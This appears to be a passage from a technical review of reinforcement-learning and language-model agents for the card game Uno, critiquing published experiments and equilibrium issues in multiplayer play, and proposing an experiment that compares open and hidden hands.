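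The same caution applies to the program used as the opponent. Provost and colleagues describe its exploitability as close to zero, but their main evidence is that the program beat Slumbot by 19.4 ± 4.1 big blinds per 100 hands. Slumbot's 2016 version lost about 400 big blinds per 100 hands to local best response, so a policy could beat Slumbot by 19 and still be far from equilibrium.

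## What the experiments with Uno show

Most learning agents for Uno have trained against opponents who choose their cards at random. These opponents never change how they play, so the agents faced the single-agent problem described earlier, in which nobody needs to bluff and self-play cannot cycle. We can therefore learn more from their results about Uno's luck and late rewards than about hidden information.

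### Q-learning with tree search

Li tried to correct two problems with Q-learning in Uno: rewards arrive only at the end of the game, and value estimates are too high. Q-learning overestimates values because its target uses the highest estimate among the next moves. If three moves are all worth 0 but the estimates are 0.1, 0 and −0.1, the target uses 0.1. Double Q-learning reduces this bias by choosing the move with one network and taking that move's value from an older copy of the network, whose errors are somewhat different.

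Li added tree search to double Q-learning during training. Before each of the agent's moves, the program runs 50 simulations from the current position:

1. On the agent's turns, the program picks the move with the highest sum of its estimated value and a bonus for moves it has tried less often.
2. The other players follow their own policies until the agent's next turn.
3. When the simulation reaches a new situation, the network estimates the value of each legal move there. If the game ends first, the program uses the result.
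4. The program averages this value into its estimates for the agent's earlier moves.

The agent then usually plays the move with the highest average. Training pulls the network's estimate for that move towards two targets, the search average and the ordinary double Q-learning target. In the second target, Li adds a bonus to the reward equal to the number of simulated wins minus simulated losses, divided by 50. Ten wins and five losses give a bonus of 0.1.

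The network has only about 23,500 weights and outputs a value for each of the 61 actions. In tests it played without search. Li compared it with ordinary double Q-learning, Monte Carlo learning and neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), using 10,000 games for the direct matches. Each row of the table is one match-up.

| Players | With tree search | Double Q-learning | Monte Carlo | NFSP | Equal share |
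|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40% | 35% | 25% | – | 33% |
| 3 | 40% | 36% | – | 24% | 33% |
| 3 | 44% | – | 28% | 28% | 33% |
| 4 | 32% | 27% | 20% | 21% | 25% |

Against random players, the agent trained with search won about 47.5 per cent of three-player games and 37.5 per cent of four-player games. It also improved faster than the others early in training.

Over 10,000 games, luck would typically shift each win rate by only about half a percentage point. But Li gives a margin after each rate, such as 35% ± 0.048, without explaining it. If these margins are fractions, some amount to several percentage points, which makes the lead over double Q-learning less certain.

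The gains in average reward that the paper reports are also ten times too large. For the three-player game, it reports gains of 0.6 to 1.3 in average reward and 3 to 6.5 percentage points in win rate. A win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, so a 3-point gain in win rate raises the average reward by 0.06, and a 6.5-point gain raises it by 0.13.

### Problems with the comparison

Each of Li's agents was the only learner at its table during training. This put NFSP at a disadvantage, because it is designed for agents that respond to each other's average policies. The network tested for NFSP imitates all of the agent's past responses, including poor early ones. NFSP's low scores are therefore weak evidence about how well it would learn Uno by self-play.

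The methods trained for the same number of games, but the search gave Li's agent much more simulated play per game. Ordinary double Q-learning might have closed some of the gap with the same computing time. Li also did not test the search targets and the reward bonus separately, so the experiment does not show which helped.

The simulations may have used the real hidden cards. The published pseudocode moves the game environment forward, and Li does not describe redealing the unseen cards first. If so, the finished agent would not be cheating, since it plays without search, but its value estimates could be too high.

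Ann's choice between a red 4 and a Wild shows why. The red 4 was worth 0.1 if Ben held the red 7 and 0.5 if he held the yellow 7, while the Wild was worth 0.3 in both cases. If Ben plays at random, he has the red 7 one time in five. A search that used his real hand could choose the Wild against the red 7 and the red 4 against the yellow 7, for an average of

0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.46.

Ann cannot see his hand, so the best she can do is 0.42. If the search passes 0.46 back to her previous turn, the result is strategy fusion, which makes her earlier moves look too good. Li wanted to reduce this kind of overestimation.

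The reward bonus can also change what the agent tries to do, because it is not potential-based. Suppose that on each of three turns, 20 more simulations end in a win than in a loss. The agent collects 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 in bonuses, more than the 1 it receives for winning. It could score more by staying close to victory than by winning at once. The strict rules limit this, since the agent cannot choose to draw when it has a playable card.

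The input to Li's agents includes only their own hand and the top discard, so they cannot detect when the next player has one card left, which is when a Skip or a Draw Two is most useful. Li estimates that leaving out everything else reduces the number of possible inputs from 10¹²⁶ to 10⁷². But some of the omitted information is public, so the agents face a harder game than the rules require. Li did not compare the reduced input with the full one.

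Li also reports that the agent surpassed average human players, based on a win rate of about 54 per cent in 100 two-player games. Li's own side supplied the human players, and the standard error is 5 percentage points, so the result is compatible with equal strength. The agent did learn some sensible habits. With two cards left, for example, it saves a Wild or Wild Draw Four for last. Either can always be played as the last card, because the restriction on Wild Draw Four applies only when a player also holds a card of the current colour.

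### Other agents and language models

Zha and colleagues trained deep Q-learning and NFSP agents on Uno. Both made only minor progress and were unstable. Deep Q-learning beat NFSP by an average of 0.043 points over 10,000 games, which corresponds to winning 52.1 per cent of them. Zha and colleagues warn that results against random players are not enough to evaluate an algorithm.

Several researchers have since tested language models. *UNO Arena for Evaluating Sequential Decision-Making Capability of Large Language Models* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a version in which the game ends when the draw pile runs out and the player with the fewest cards wins. *Can Large Language Models Master Complex Card Games?* tested models with prompts alone and after training on the winning moves from games between a rule-based program and a random player. *LLMs as Agentic Cooperative Players in Multiplayer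 UNO* used prompts alone. The table shows results from two-player games against random opponents.

| Player | Study | Games | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Qin and colleagues | 500 | 63.2% |
| GLM4-9B, trained on eight card games | *Can Large Language Models Master Complex Card Games?* | 500 | 62.6% |
| Deep Q-learning agent | Qin and colleagues | 500 | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | *Can Large Language Models Master Complex Card Games?* | 500 | 57.4% |
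| Mistral-Small-24B | *LLMs as Agentic Cooperative Players in Multiplayer UNO* | 10,000 | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | *LLMs as Agentic Cooperative Players in Multiplayer UNO* | 10,000 | 51.4% |

The rules and prompts differ between studies, and the standard error over 500 games is about 2 percentage points, so small differences mean little. Much stronger language models have appeared since. Still, all of these players won less than two-thirds of their games against opponents who chose at random.

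Hidden hands alone do not explain such narrow margins. Patwa's four agents for Big 2, another card game with hidden hands, won 79 to 85 per cent of their four-player games against random opponents, while Li's agent won 37.5 per cent in four-player Uno. The training methods and inputs differed, but Uno also gives players fewer chances to use skill. *Can Large Language Models Master Complex Card Games?* recorded 50,000 Uno games in which each player had about 21 turns. The winner had more than one legal move on only about eight of those turns.

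A single decision can still matter a lot. Qin and colleagues estimated each player's chance of winning by simulating random play from the current position, and in one game a player's estimated chance fell by more than 34 percentage points in a single round. They also used these simulations to identify the best move. When there were two options and one was much better by this measure, GPT-4 chose it 61 per cent of the time and the deep Q-learning agent 55 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. However, the best move against random play may be wrong against a skilled opponent.

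Qin and colleagues also tested whether a summary of the cards already played helps. When Gemini Pro reconsidered each move using this summary and some strategic advice, it won 56.5 per cent of 200 games against an ordinary version of itself. Without the summary, it won 52.5 per cent. This suggests that the summary helps, but with so few games, a difference of 4 points could easily be luck.

*Training a Deep Q-Network to Master Uno* (Alshehri, 2026) describes a personal project with a richer input that includes an estimate of the opponent's cards. In 100,000 random two-player games, the median length was 37 turns, but one game in a hundred lasted more than 167 turns and the longest took 418. The player who went first won 51.07 per cent of the games, which agrees with *LLMs as Agentic Cooperative Players in Multiplayer UNO*, where a random player in the second seat won 48.96 per cent.

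Alshehri's results for the trained agent are harder to believe. The agent reportedly beat both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash by 80 games to 20, and lost to Claude Opus 4.5 by the same score. An 80 per cent win rate is far higher than any result in the table against random players. Either the agent was exceptionally strong, or the two language models played worse than random, perhaps because of a fault in the test. Alshehri limited the language models' answers to 50 tokens (words or parts of words) and does not report the prompts or the agent's final win rate against random players, so these matches are poor evidence of how well any of the players understood Uno.

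### What a third player changes

Equilibrium play loses its guarantee with three players even if all the cards are face up. In an earlier example, Ann could not win, but her next card determined whether Ben or Cara would win. Suppose Ben moves just before her. He can play a card that gives him a 40 per cent chance of winning, or one that lets Ann choose the winner.

| Ben's choice | Ann would favour Ben | Ann would favour Cara |
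|---|---|---|
| Take the 40% chance | Ben wins 40% of the time | Ben wins 40% of the time |
| Leave it to Ann | Ben always wins | Ben never wins |

In one equilibrium, Ann favours Ben and he leaves the decision to her, and in another, she favours Cara and Ben takes the 40 per cent chance. Ann loses either way, so she has no reason to change. But if Ben has learned the first equilibrium and Ann the second, he never wins. In a two-player zero-sum game, players can combine policies from different equilibria without this problem.

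*Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which three players simultaneously choose 0 or 1. If all three agree, everyone scores 0. Otherwise the two in the majority gain ½ each and the odd one out loses 1. It is an equilibrium for everyone to choose 0 or for everyone to choose 1. An agent that has learned to choose 0 loses 1 point every game if it meets two players who always choose 1. Choosing at random with equal probability limits its average loss to ½, and no policy can guarantee better.

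Self-play cannot solve this, because the right choice depends on the habits of players the agent has not played against. Ge and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent can secure an equal share only if its opponents all use the same policy and do not adapt too freely, and if the agent learns from how they play.

The convergence theorems for fictitious play and CFR also no longer apply, as earlier sections explained. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, prove a guarantee for some games that nearly divide into separate two-player contests. Uno doesn't divide this neatly. When Ann skips Ben, for example, she also brings Cara's turn forward.

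*LLMs as Agentic Cooperative Players in Multiplayer UNO* tested whether one player could deliberately help another. In three-player games between two rule-based programs and a player that moved at random, the second program won 35 per cent of the games. The researchers then replaced the random player with a language model and told it to help that program win. The program's win rate rose most with Llama 3.3 70B, to 35.96 per cent, an increase that was just statistically significant. But the researchers tried eight combinations of model and prompt, and if none had any effect, there was still about a one in three chance that at least one would pass the same test by luck.

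### Pluribus

The six-player poker program Pluribus succeeded without the guarantees available in two-player games. Brown and Sandholm (2019) designed it to consistently beat strong human players at no-limit hold'em, rather than to find an equilibrium.

Pluribus learned a rough policy for the whole game with a sampled form of counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), then improved it by searching during play. The first stage took eight days on one 64-core server and would have cost about $144 at cloud prices. With six players, CFR still keeps average regret small and learns to avoid moves that are always worse than some alternative.

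Brown and Sandholm tested the program in two ways, with results corrected for luck:

| Players at the table | Hands | Pluribus's winnings per hand, in thousandths of a big blind |
|---|---|---|
| Five professionals and one copy of Pluribus | 10,000 | 48 ± 25 |
| One professional and five copies of Pluribus | 10,000 | 32 ± 15 |

The margins are standard errors, and both results were statistically significant. The copies could not coordinate against the human, because Pluribus had no information about who its opponents were and did not adapt to them.

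This success may not carry over fully to Uno. Poker players often fold early, which leaves only two or three in the hand. In Uno everyone plays until somebody wins, so a losing player can still influence which opponent wins.

### Sorting Uno's difficulties by cause

The table separates the difficulties that come from hidden hands from those that would remain if everyone played with their cards face up.

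| Difficulty | Main cause | Would open hands remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| A move's value depends on how opponents chose their earlier cards | Hidden hands | Yes, with two players |
| Good play may require random choices | Hidden hands | Yes, with two players |
| A search can wrongly use cards that the player cannot see | Hidden hands and draw pile | Only for the hands |
| The same move wins one game and loses the next | Mostly shuffling | Only partly |
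| One result has to teach the agent about many moves | Length and scoring | No |
| Equilibrium play guarantees no particular result | Three or more players | No |
| There are too many situations to list | Number of cards | No |

Uno can be hard even without opponents or hidden cards. In *UNO is hard, even for a single player*, Demaine et al. (2014) studied a simplified version in which one player tries to get rid of a set of visible cards. Deciding whether this is possible is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every case quickly as the number of cards grows. The difficulty is finding an order in which each card matches the one before it.

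Adding an opponent does not necessarily make the problem harder. Demaine and colleagues found that a competitive two-player version can be solved in polynomial time. Both results concern simplified games with any number of cards, so they do not measure how hard the real 108-card game is.

### An experiment with open and closed hands

None of these experiments changes only whether players can see each other's hands. Two-player Uno would be the best setting for an experiment that does, because an equilibrium policy still guarantees a minimum expected result with two players. Agents would see their own hand and all public information in a closed version of the game, and the opponent's hand as well in an open version. The deck, rules and rewards would be the same in both, and the order of the draw pile would stay hidden.

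A quick first test would be to train agents against a random opponent in each version. The opponent would ignore the extra information, so the difference in win rates would show how much seeing the opponent's hand helps the agent. Detecting a difference of 2 percentage points at two standard errors would take about 5,000 test games per version. These would take little time, since Zha and colleagues needed about 83 minutes for a million random games on one processor. Training several agents in each version would matter more, because the results could otherwise depend on one lucky run.

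In a second test, researchers could train PPO through self-play in both versions, with and without an entropy bonus. If hidden hands are the problem, removing the bonus should lower performance more in the closed version, where good play sometimes has to be random.

Win rates would not be enough to judge this test, because the best possible rate may differ between the two versions. Exploitability would be a fairer measure, but calculating it exactly would require a much smaller game, perhaps with two colours, three numbers and three cards per hand. Ending the game when the draw pile runs out, as Qin and colleagues do, would also limit its length. In full-sized Uno, researchers could train exploiters instead.

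Comparing further versions would separate hidden information from chance:

| Version | Hidden hands | Luck after the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary two-player Uno | Yes | Yes |
| Open hands | No | Yes |
| Open hands and a visible draw pile | No | No |
| Closed hands and a visible draw pile, with some cards set aside unseen | Yes | No |

In the last version, the cards are set aside because a player who could see the whole draw pile would otherwise know the opponent's hand by elimination. If showing the draw pile helped but opening the hands barely did, luck in the draws would be the larger obstacle. If agents learned slowly in all four versions, the more likely causes would be the length of the game, its late rewards or the difficulty of planning which card to play next.
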